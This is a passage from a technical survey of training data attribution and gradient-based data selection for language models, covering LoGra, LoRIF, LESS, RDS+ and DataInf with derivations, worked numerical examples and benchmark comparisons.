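LoGra, a method by Choe and colleagues, uses the structure of a layer's gradient to avoid the enormous random matrix. For each token, backpropagation through a linear layer gives the layer's input and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The gradient of the weight matrix is the sum of the outer products of these two vectors over all tokens. If the rows of $X$ are the inputs and the rows of $\delta Y$ are the output gradients, the weight gradient is $G = \delta Y^{\top}X$.

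LoGra projects the two sides separately, with one small random matrix for the inputs and another for the outputs:

$$M = P_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, G\, P_{\text{in}} = (\delta Y P_{\text{out}})^{\top}(X P_{\text{in}})$$

The right-hand side can be computed without forming $G$. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls this order "project-then-combine". Reducing both sides of a 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 32 dimensions gives a 32 by 32 matrix of 1,024 numbers. The two projection matrices together have 262,144 entries, whereas a single matrix projecting the whole gradient to 1,024 numbers would have 17 billion.

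$M$ has the same form as an adapter gradient. If a small trainable matrix sat between $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$, its gradient would be $M$. But $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are fixed random matrices shared by all examples, so the score does not depend on the scale of a trained $B$ and $A$.

### Storing two vectors instead of a matrix

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, shorten the record further by approximating $M$ as the product of two vectors, $u v^{\top}$. With 32 dimensions on each side, this rank-1 approximation takes 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. The dot product of two such matrices is easy to compute without rebuilding them, and adding it up over the layers gives the score:

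$$\sum_{\text{layers}} (u_q^{\top}u_z)(v_q^{\top}v_z)$$

The approximation works well if a few directions account for most of an example's gradient, but it is less accurate when the gradients from different tokens point in many directions.

Li, Le and colleagues tested how much accuracy the compression loses on GPT-2 by retraining the model on subsets of the data and measuring how well the scores predicted the retrained models' outputs. Even rank 1 kept a useful part of the signal. A larger projection improved the scores more than a higher rank did, and used less space. Quadrupling the number of entries in $M$ only doubles the storage, because each of the two vectors doubles in length, while quadrupling the rank quadruples the storage.

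The smaller records also make repeated queries faster. LoGra took 211 seconds to score 233,000 examples against 1,000 queries, and 96% of that time was spent loading gradients. Rank-1 storage cut the total time to 11 seconds, and compressing the curvature correction reduced it to 7.

Compression limits later analysis. Yu and colleagues could not apply their top-ten-token averaging to standard TRAK, another influence method, because it projects the whole gradient and leaves no per-token scores.

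### SimpleLoRIF and its ablation

Reddy and colleagues simplified LoRIF into SimpleLoRIF, which keeps the two-sided projection and rank-1 storage but drops the curvature correction and computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks. They used it for their one-hour pass over Tulu 3, which works out to about 33 examples per second on each GPU.

Reddy and colleagues justify dropping the curvature correction on the grounds that they use the scores only to rank examples for removal, not to predict how much the loss will change. This argument is incomplete, because the correction can also change the ranking. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). The plain dot products are 2 and 1.5. If the loss curves ten times as sharply in the first direction as in the second, the correction reduces the first score to 0.2 and leaves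 the second at 1.5, which reverses the ranking. Whether the plain ranking is good enough therefore has to be tested by experiment.

Restricting the blocks saves most of the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Backpropagation starts at the output and works down through the network, so it can stop at the lowest block the method needs. The forward pass still runs through the whole model. The GPU also stores activations for only four blocks, which leaves room for larger batches.

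Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks through an ablation that varied only that number. They trained a model on maths problems and recorded which test problems it could newly solve. They scored each test problem by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the closest gradient in the training set. The AUC, which measures how well these scores separated the newly solved problems from the rest, was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four. Using six or eight blocks raised it little further.

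These numbers provide little evidence about diagnosis. The ablation ranked test problems, not training examples, and it concerned useful maths skills rather than harmful behaviour. It also didn't test whether removing the closest training examples made the new skill disappear. An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and the difference between two and four blocks is small compared with how far both are from perfect separation.

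The projection's size had little effect in this ablation, although Li, Le and colleagues found that it had a large effect on GPT-2. The ablation used a nearest-neighbour comparison, which can succeed with rough similarities, whereas they were predicting the outputs of retrained models, which depends on the combined scores of many examples.

### Which layers to use

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier argument against using late layers. At the time, many implementations used only a classifier's final layer to save computation. Yeh and colleagues noticed that nearly every example uses the parameters there, and that different examples push them in opposite directions. These updates mostly cancel during training, so the parameters hardly move, but the large gradients still count in full in a dot product between two individual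 examples.

One measure of this cancellation is the total length of the per-example gradients, weighted by learning rate, divided by the distance the parameters actually moved. In a small news classifier, this ratio was 16,789 for the bias terms and 2,555 for the other weights. The 102 bias terms moved much less than the other weights, yet their gradients had a greater total length.

Yeh and colleagues instead applied TracIn to the word embeddings, the model's first layer. They tested this by removing up to 100 of the highest-scoring examples from a training set of 50,000 and retraining a BERT classifier. On news articles, this lowered the model's output for the correct class by 0.166 on average when the scores came from the word embeddings, and by 0.021 when they came from the last layer. This is stronger evidence than the maths ablation because it involved retraining. But they limit their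 finding to models trained to produce a single classification, and caution that it may not hold for models that generate text.

A later study disputes both the explanation and the preferred layer. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added noise to classification datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained four language models. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after filtering by that layer. In the larger models, the early and middle attention layers generally worked best, and the final classification layer was usually the worst. On Mistral 7B, the gap between the best and worst layers was 10–15%. But for Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layer beat removing examples at random.

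How the scores were combined also mattered. Averaging lets a few large scores dominate, so Vitel and Chhabra also tried voting, in which each layer and validation example votes for the training examples to remove. With voting, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from twelfth to joint first among the configurations they compared. Within the LoRA adapters, using the $B$ matrices of the attention layers' value projections identified the most mislabelled examples.

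SimpleLoRIF's use of the last four blocks does not directly contradict these findings. Yeh and colleagues criticized the single layer that turns a finished representation into a class, while a transformer block contains attention and other processing below that layer. *Influcoder* likewise leaves out the output layer, along with the word embeddings, because both are noisy. But the maths ablation does not show that late blocks are the best choice, because it compared different numbers of blocks at the top of the network and never tested four late blocks against four from the middle.

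Reddy and colleagues chose the late blocks because their gradients take little compute, which matters for a dataset of almost a million examples. The developer's dataset is about a ninth of that size. With a small model, the developer could run a full backward pass and compare the rankings from early, middle and late blocks before deciding which to trust.

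## LESS: choosing instruction data by gradient similarity

Xia and colleagues built LESS for developers who have a large pool of instruction data but only a few examples of the ability they want a model to learn. The method estimates how much a training step on each candidate would lower the loss on those examples, and the developer fine-tunes on the highest-ranked candidates. The estimate is TracIn's sum over checkpoints, with several changes to suit language models.

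### A warmup run to obtain checkpoints

TracIn uses checkpoints from the training run it explains. When a developer is selecting data, that run has not happened yet, and its checkpoints will depend on which examples the developer picks. Xia and colleagues therefore use checkpoints from a warmup run, in which they fine-tune a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. They save a checkpoint and the optimizer's state after each epoch, then score the whole pool at all four checkpoints.

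For Llama-2-7B, the adapter had rank 128 and 135 million parameters, and Xia and colleagues compressed its gradients by random projection.

### Adam updates for the candidates

The Adam optimizer does not move the parameters along the raw gradient. For every parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients, known as momentum, and a running average $v$ of their squares. A step on candidate $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma(z;\theta)$, where

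$$\Gamma(z;\theta) = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}}, \qquad m' \propto \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z;\theta), \qquad v' \propto \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z;\theta)^2$$

All operations apply to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The proportionality signs indicate that the formulas omit a correction that matters mainly in the first steps. The values of $m$ and $v$ come from the optimizer state saved in the warmup run.

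The first-order estimate of the change in the query's loss then becomes

$$\ell(q;\theta') - \ell(q;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(q;\theta), \Gamma(z;\theta)\rangle$$

The query $q$ keeps its raw gradient because the model isn't trained on it, and the gradient is only used to measure how the query's loss responds when the parameters move. The estimate is therefore no longer symmetric, since a step on $z$ can reduce the loss on $q$ by a different amount than a step on $q$ would reduce the loss on $z$.

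Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients usually around 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Ignoring momentum, a candidate with the gradient (10, 0.1) has an Adam update of about (1, 1). If the query's gradient is (0, 1), its cosine similarity is 0.01 with the candidate's raw gradient but 0.71 with the Adam update. Adam moves the second parameter as far as the first, so similarity to the raw gradient badly understates how much the step helps this query.

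### Why long responses have small gradients

The loss on a response is an average over its tokens, so the response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. Averaging keeps the component that the token gradients share and partly cancels the rest. If the token gradients were independent and had no shared component, the average over 100 tokens would be about a tenth as long as a single token's gradient. Xia and colleagues doubt that tokens in the same text are independent, but in all their datasets they found that longer responses tended to have smaller gradients and smaller Adam updates.

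A ranking by dot product therefore favors short responses, as the three examples from the TracIn calculation illustrate. The query's gradient at checkpoint 1 was (1, 1). To keep the numbers simple, this illustration uses raw gradients instead of Adam updates.

| Example | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.71 |
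| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.32 |

If B is a one-word answer and A is a paragraph, B ranks first by dot product largely because its short length gives it a larger gradient. Cosine similarity ignores gradient magnitude and ranks A first.

Xia and colleagues selected data both ways and trained Llama-2-7B on each selection. They used three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; TydiQA, which has reading-comprehension questions in nine languages; and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the benchmark scores and the average length, in tokens, of the selected responses. Randomly selected responses averaged about 105 tokens.

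| Benchmark | Score, cosine | Score, dot product | Score, random | Length, cosine | Length, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 15 | 11 |
| TydiQA | 56.2 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 44 | 20 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 101 | 19 |

With the dot product, models trained on the selected data scored slightly worse than models trained on random data on two of the three benchmarks. The drop was largest on BBH, which requires the model to write out its reasoning, and 19-token answers teach it little about how to do that. The examples selected for MMLU were short even with cosine similarity, which makes sense because MMLU answers are single letters.

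Xia and colleagues regard the cosine as a workaround. They would rather select individual tokens, since some tokens in a response may help the query while others do not. But that requires a separate gradient for each token, which took too much computation. They also warn that a single average may represent a long, open-ended response poorly.

### From a few query examples to a ranking

A benchmark such as TydiQA has several subtasks, one for each language. LESS first averages the gradients of the query examples within each subtask. If $Q_j$ is the set of query examples for subtask $j$ and $\bar\nabla\ell(Q_j;\theta_i)$ is their average gradient at checkpoint $i$, the score of candidate $z$ is

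$$\text{LESS}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\!\big(\bar\nabla\ell(Q_j;\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z;\theta_i)\big)$$

Here $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during epoch $i$. The learning rate changes within an epoch, and averaging it keeps a candidate from scoring higher just because it would have been sampled when the rate was higher.

Taking the maximum favors candidates that are very useful for one subtask. Suppose one candidate scores 0.9 for Bengali and 0 for Finnish, while another scores 0.5 for both. The second has the higher average, but LESS ranks the first higher. This suits a pool in which few examples help with every subtask, but it doesn't guarantee that each subtask gets its share of the selected examples.

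The developer keeps the top 5% of the ranking, about 13,500 examples in the original experiments, and trains a new model on it.

Most of the computation goes into the gradients, which took 48 hours on one A100 GPU for that pool. The developer can reuse the stored gradients for any number of target tasks, since a new task requires only the gradients of its few query examples and a comparison that takes less than a minute.

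### The original results

The pool combined four public datasets. Two of them, FLAN V2 and CoT, consist of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, and CoT adds written-out reasoning. The others, Dolly and Open Assistant, contain answers and conversations that people wrote. None had obvious training examples for the three benchmarks. The query sets were small: 285 examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and only nine for TydiQA. These were the scores for Llama-2-7B:

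| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection by 2.6 to 3.7 points, which is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 across its three runs. But in these runs it beat the full pool only on TydiQA. Xia and colleagues write that 5% of the data "often" outperforms all of it. This claim rests mainly on the results for Mistral-7B, where the LESS selection beat the full pool on all three benchmarks. With Llama-2-13B, it did so only on TydiQA, by 0.3 points.

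On MMLU, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B both scored higher before any fine-tuning than after training on the data LESS selected for them. The top-ranked examples can be the most useful in a pool and still not improve the model.

Selection can also discard too much data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model trained on the 5% chosen by LESS scored 21.0, compared with 17.0 for a random 5% and 30.5 for the full pool. Xia and colleagues attribute the shortfall against the full pool to the many maths problems in the CoT dataset, most of which a 5% limit excludes.

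LESS can select examples that look unlike the query. For a Bengali question about a passage, keyword search and a method that compared hidden states both returned Bengali examples of other tasks, such as filling in a missing word or classifying hate speech. LESS returned an English question about a passage. In this case, gradient similarity matched the type of task rather than the language, which is useful when the relevant examples don't resemble the behaviour being studied. Xia and colleagues found no visible pattern in the examples with negative scores.

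### Which parts of the method matter

Xia and colleagues changed one part of LESS at a time where possible and repeated the selection for Llama-2-7B. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.0 |
| No warmup, plain gradients | 46.2 |
| Warmup on 5%, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Warmup on 5%, four checkpoints (default) | 49.3 |
| Warmup on 25% | 49.9 |
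| Warmup on the full pool | 50.5 |
| Warmup on the full pool, plain gradients | 49.7 |
| Warmup on the full pool, only the signs of the gradients | 47.8 |

Without a warmup run, selection was hardly better than chance. Starting from the chat version of Llama-2, which was already instruction-tuned on other data, did not help either. Skipping the warmup also meant there was no optimizer state, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients instead of Adam updates. But plain gradients lowered performance by only 0.8 points when the warmup run covered the full pool, so the missing warmup probably caused most of the 3.1-point drop.

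The evidence for Adam updates themselves is weaker. Their advantage of 50.5 to 49.7 comes mostly from BBH, where they scored 41.9 against 40.0. On TydiQA, plain gradients scored slightly higher, 58.1 against 57.9. Both versions used a warmup run on all the data, so the comparison does not show how much Adam updates add when the warmup uses the default 5%. The theoretical case for them is strong, but a developer who has lost the optimizer state could probably still get a useful ranking from plain gradients.

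A longer warmup run improves the selection, but with quickly diminishing returns. It also undermines the purpose of the method, since a developer who warms up on the full pool has already done the training that selection was supposed to avoid.

### Using one model to choose data for another

Using a small model to choose data for a large one would greatly reduce the compute needed for the gradients. This should work when the similarities between examples are roughly the same in both models. Xia and colleagues tested it by selecting data with Llama-2-7B and using that data to train Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer.

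| Benchmark | Random 5% | Selected with Llama-2-7B | Selected with Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| TydiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

On these benchmarks the borrowed selection did nearly as well as Mistral's own, and on TydiQA it did better.

Selecting data with Pythia, an older family of open models, was less reliable. It worked well within the family. On TydiQA, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 32.6 after training on data selected with the one-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9 for random data. But when Llama-2-7B was trained on data selected with Pythia models of three sizes, it scored 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random data. These figures come from single runs on one benchmark, so the size of the failure is uncertain, but they show that a ranking made with one model may be of little use for another.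 A developer can check this only by training the second model.

### Hidden states instead of gradients

As a baseline, Xia and colleagues used representation-based data selection (RDS), which selects data using hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers with which a model represents a token inside one of its layers. RDS used the final-layer hidden state of each text's last token, and the data it selected was worse than random data on all three benchmarks.

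A year later, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, reached the opposite ranking. Their version, RDS+, averages the hidden states $h_i$ of all $L$ tokens and gives later tokens more weight:

$$e(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+L}$$

In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because each token's hidden state can reflect only the text up to that point. The similarity between a candidate and a query example is the cosine similarity of their weighted averages. RDS+ needs one forward pass per text and no warmup run or gradients.

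Ivison and colleagues also replaced the maximum with a round-robin rule, which gives every query example an equal share of the selection. They go through the query examples in turn and take the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the selection is full.

All the weights of Llama-2-7B were fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected from a pool of 200,000, with a separate selection for each of seven benchmarks. RDS+ averaged 46.4, LESS 44.2, and a random sample balanced across the pool's sources 42.2. The gap between RDS+ and LESS varied by benchmark.

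| Benchmark | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |

LESS beat RDS+ on GSM8K and TydiQA, but its worst result by far was on code, where it scored well below random selection. Without the code benchmark, RDS+'s average lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 0.6. That benchmark has only 148 test problems, and each result for LESS and RDS+ comes from a single run. The table is therefore good evidence that hidden states can compete with gradients, but weaker evidence that they are better in general.

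When Ivison and colleagues used only the last token, as Xia and colleagues had, the average was 45.4, still above LESS, so the new weighting of tokens does not explain the reversal. The two studies also differ in their pools, benchmarks, training methods and selection rules, and neither separates the effects of these differences.

RDS+ has a clearer advantage in compute. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, scoring a pool with LESS at three checkpoints takes 4.5 times as much compute as scoring it with RDS+. When they enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples and still selected 10,000, the RDS+ average rose from 46.4 to 50.5, while four of the other methods got worse. They didn't have enough compute to run LESS on the larger pool, so the study doesn't compare the two methods at that size.

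Scoring a large pool is worth the compute only if the developer also selects a lot of data. When RDS+ selected 326,000 of the 5.8 million examples for all seven benchmarks at once, the average score was 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random data and 49.5 for Tulu 2, a hand-assembled mixture of the same size. With the compute for scoring included, RDS+ overtook random selection only at about this size. For smaller selections, training on more random data would have been a better use of the same compute.

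### Training on near and distant examples

The studies above compare whole methods, so a good result may come from the similarity measure or from the rule that uses similarities to select data. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) test the two separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*.

Their first experiment tests LESS gradients, RDS+ and a separate text-embedding model as similarity measures on five benchmarks. For each measure, they ordered a pool of about 198,000 examples by closeness to the query examples and cut it into ten equal bands. They then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band and measured the loss on the query examples and the score on the benchmark's test questions. If a measure works, both should get steadily worse with distance.

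With LESS, the query loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on every benchmark. With the other two measures, the loss barely followed distance, and on some benchmarks it was lowest in the farthest band. The result for LESS held for four newer models and for a second pool, Dolci Instruct. When Nayak and colleagues split the nearest band into ten further bands, the query loss still rose with distance.

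This is the best evidence so far that gradient similarity measures what it was derived to measure. It is stronger evidence than a good benchmark score for the top 5% because it tests the whole ranking. The outcome is the loss on the query examples, the quantity the first-order estimate is about.

Task performance followed distance less reliably. For Llama-2-7B, test scores fell as LESS distance increased on four of the five benchmarks. But in the nearest band, the text-embedding model's selection scored higher than the LESS selection on four of the five, despite a much higher query loss. Within the nearest tenth of the pool, finer differences in LESS distance had little effect on test scores. The link between distance and performance was also weaker on the BBH and code benchmarks for SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, newer models trained on far more text.

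### How the loss can fall while answers get worse

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a reference answer, while a benchmark checks whether the model's own answer is right. Suppose a reference answer has ten tokens, of which nine are routine wording and one states which of two options is correct. Before fine-tuning, the model gives each routine token a probability of 0.5 and the correct option 0.6. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. The average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.19 because the routine tokens became much more likely, but the model now picks the wrong option.

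Examples that teach the format of an answer can therefore score well on gradient similarity without teaching the skill. Xia and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they plotted validation loss and accuracy during training for three models. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the most accurate. The gap between loss and accuracy is likely to be widest for long answers, where only a few of the hundreds of tokens determine whether the answer is correct.

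### Selection rules and random subsets

Nayak and colleagues next varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000, with three training runs for each setting. They used the round-robin rule throughout. LESS had the lowest query loss on all five benchmarks at every size. Its test scores were clearly the highest on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ scored highest on GSM8K, and random data was competitive on the code benchmark at the larger sizes.

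This partly answers Ivison and colleagues, whose pool and round-robin rule Nayak and colleagues reused. LESS came out ahead on TydiQA in both studies, but their results conflict on BBH and GSM8K. The results also depend on the pool. With Dolci Instruct, LESS kept its lead on TydiQA across models, but RDS+ and the text-embedding model often matched or beat it on BBH, GSM8K and code.

The selection rule also affected the results. When every rule used LESS gradients to measure similarity, the original method's rule, which ranks each candidate by its single best match, did worse than the others on three of the five benchmarks. Nayak and colleagues suggest that it picks examples close to only some of the queries. Round-robin selection worked best for small selections. For larger ones, rules based on optimal transport did better; these spread the selection over the candidates to match the query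 set as a whole. These patterns did not hold on Dolci Instruct, where no rule was consistently best.

As the selections grew, random subsets caught up, often matching or beating many of the selection methods, including on TydiQA and MMLU-Pro. The original LESS setting of about 13,500 examples is larger than any size in this study, in the range where careful selection helps least. Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning, so there was no gain for selection to increase.

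Nayak and colleagues support this with a proven bound on how much worse a random subset can be than the subset closest to the query. The term that depends on the number of selected examples $B$ shrinks as $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With the 8,192 dimensions of a LESS gradient, going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces that term by only about 0.04%, so the bound, taken literally, is almost uninformative at the sizes a developer would use. They note that the gradients may vary in far fewer dimensions, which would tighten the bound. The proof also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which language models do not have. The measurements are therefore a better reason than the theorem to include a random baseline.

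Their results also show that the cosine did not fully remove the preference for short responses. In selections of 10,000, LESS still chose shorter texts than RDS+ or the embedding model on every benchmark. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer texts help explain why those two methods did well at larger selection sizes. Momentum may contribute to LESS's preference for short responses. LESS adds the same running average $m$ to every candidate's gradient before taking the cosine, and this shared part makes up more of the update when the candidate's own gradient is small. A long response that matches the query well can therefore have a lower cosine than a short one that matches equally well.

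Finally, Nayak and colleagues returned to using small models to reduce the compute needed for selection. When used to train Llama-2-7B, data selected with either of two 135-million-parameter SmolLM models matched or beat random data on all five benchmarks, and in some cases beat data selected with Llama-2-7B itself. Data selected with the slightly larger Pythia-160M did no better than random data on several of them. Size alone therefore does not determine which models can replace a larger one for selection, and Nayak and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's suitability and its amount of pretraining data either.

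### Limits that Xia and colleagues acknowledge

A LESS score sums the estimated effects of single optimization steps over four checkpoints. Xia and colleagues state that this kind of estimate cannot answer counterfactual questions about a whole training run, such as how the model would have turned out without a given example. Their experiments don't answer such questions either. They find that training on the top-scoring 5% of examples produces the wanted ability, but they don't test whether the ability disappears when those examples are removed from the full pool.

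The score also rates each example independently of the others. It counts two copies as twice as useful as one, although the second usually teaches the model much less than the first. Near-copies of one highly ranked example could therefore all be selected, displacing more varied examples that would have been more useful. For this reason, one of the rules that Nayak and colleagues tested gives less weight to candidates in crowded regions. It was among the better rules for larger selections from their main pool. Xia and colleagues considered methods that model how examples interact, but found them too computationally demanding for language models.

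The last limit is the choice of loss. LESS selects data to lower cross-entropy on a few reference answers, but lower cross-entropy does not always mean better behaviour. The derivation would work for any differentiable measure. Xia and colleagues suggest a proxy for toxicity or harmfulness as one possibility, but leave testing it to future work.

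## DataInf: correcting for curvature in low-rank adapters

TracIn and LESS leave out the inverse Hessian, the part of the influence function that accounts for how the other training examples constrain the parameters. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) restore an approximation of it in *DataInf*. Their method needs little beyond the per-example gradients that TracIn already uses, and they present it as particularly suited to LoRA adapters.

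### Replacing the Hessian with gradients

Second derivatives take far more computation than gradients. When the loss is a negative log-probability, as in fine-tuning, the average of the gradients' outer products can stand in for the Hessian. If $g_i$ is the gradient of training example $i$, this second-moment matrix is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The two matrices are equal on average if the responses are random samples from the model itself. But training responses come from a dataset, so $G$ and the Hessian can differ. Suppose a model with one parameter gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9. The second derivative of its loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever answer is correct. Its squared gradient is 0.01 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". If one answer in ten is "no", the squared gradients average 0.09. If every training answer is "yes", they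 average 0.01, which is 1/9 of the true curvature. At a probability of 0.99, the average would be 1/99 of the true curvature. $G$ can therefore understate the curvature of a model that has nearly memorized its training data.

$G$ also has no inverse when a model has more parameters than training examples, because $n$ gradients cannot cover every direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to each entry on the diagonal. To keep the matrices manageable, Kwon and colleagues also use a separate block for each layer, which ignores how parameters in different layers interact. With $v_l$ for the query's gradient in layer $l$, the score of training example $k$ is

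$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l^{\top}\,(G_l + \lambda_l I)^{-1}\, g_{l,k}$$

Kwon and colleagues' formula has a minus sign in front, so their published scores have the opposite sign to the ones given here. They set $\lambda_l$ to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in the layer.

They call a score "exact" if it applies this formula without further shortcuts. Even an exact score only estimates the effect of leaving out an example. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite earlier evidence that the standard ways of making the Hessian invertible shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

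### LiSSA: approaching the inverse by iteration

Even one layer's block can be too large to invert. A rank-4 adapter on a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix has 8,192 parameters, so its block has 67 million entries. LiSSA, an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues from 2017, avoids the inversion by starting with the query's gradient and correcting it repeatedly:

$$r_0 = v, \qquad r_j = v + \big(I - (G+\lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

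If the iteration converges, it converges to $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, whose dot product with $g_k$ is the score. For a single parameter with a damped curvature of 0.5 and $v = 1$, the sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, which approaches the correct value of 2. With a damped curvature of 4, the sequence is 1, −2, 7, −20, …, which diverges. The algorithm's guarantee requires that no direction has a damped curvature above 1.

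Shrinking all the gradients first prevents the explosion but makes LiSSA converge too slowly. With a curvature of 0.001, the answer should be 1,000, but ten iterations reach only about 11. If the curvature is that small in every direction, LiSSA multiplies the query by about 11 and leaves its direction unchanged, so the ranking is the same as for the plain dot product. Kwon and colleagues saw both failures on large models. LiSSA produced invalid values in some runs, and after they rescaled the gradients, its results matched those of the dot product.

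### Averaging the inverses

DataInf makes one change to the exact formula. Instead of averaging the training examples' matrices and inverting the average, it inverts each example's matrix and averages the inverses:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

The matrix for a single example is easy to invert. It multiplies anything in the direction of $g_i$ by $\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2$, and anything perpendicular to $g_i$ by $\lambda$. The inverse has to divide by the same amounts, and the Sherman-Morrison formula writes this as

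$$\big(g_i g_i^{\top}+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

Putting this into the score leaves only dot products:

$$\text{DataInf}(z_k,q) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{\lambda_l}\left(\langle v_l, g_{l,k}\rangle - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\langle v_l,g_{l,i}\rangle\,\langle g_{l,i},g_{l,k}\rangle}{\lambda_l+\lVert g_{l,i}\rVert^2}\right)$$

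The first term in the large brackets is the plain dot product. The second reduces it if the query and example $k$ are similar mainly in directions that many training gradients share.

Computing the formula takes only two passes over the gradients, although it appears to require a dot product between every pair of training examples. The first pass builds a corrected version of the query's gradient, and the second takes the dot product of that corrected gradient with each example's gradient. Each new query requires both passes again, but the developer can reuse stored gradients.

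For $L$ layers with $D$ parameters each, the computation and memory grow as follows:

| Method | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | $nD^2L + D^3L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA with the full matrix | $nD^2L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA using only gradients | $nDL$ | $D$ |
| DataInf | $nDL$ | $D$ |

Kwon and colleagues used the faster version of LiSSA as their baseline, so DataInf's advantage in speed comes from not having to iterate.

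### How much correction the shortcut loses

DataInf averages inverses, whereas the exact calculation inverts an average, so DataInf's result is never smaller. Suppose a layer has one parameter, a damping of 1 and two training gradients, 3 and 0. The exact calculation averages the squared gradients, 9 and 0, adds the damping and inverts the result, which gives 1/5.5 = 0.18. DataInf adds the damping to each squared gradient and inverts before averaging, so it averages 1/10 and 1, which gives 0.55. The two agree only if the gradients have the same size. For matrices, the same inequality means that DataInf shrinks the sharply curved directions too little.

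DataInf can differ greatly from exact inversion in a large layer. Each example's inverse can remove at most the direction of its own gradient, with a weight of $1/n$, so in total DataInf removes less than one full direction out of thousands. If half of every gradient's squared length lies in one shared direction, in a layer with 8,192 parameters and the usual damping, DataInf roughly halves that direction relative to a flat one, while exact inversion would divide it by about 41,000. If the training gradients have little in common, DataInf hardly changes the query's direction.

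Kwon and colleagues prove that if the gradient entries and the damping are bounded, the difference between the two matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of at most order $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the layer. Their proof bounds this error by the squared spread of the individual matrices around their average, and that spread can grow in proportion to $d$ because a gradient's squared length can. An adapter's size is proportional to its rank, so going from rank 4 to rank 32 multiplies the limit by 64. The growth of the limit with adapter size is their theoretical argument for using DataInf with small adapters.

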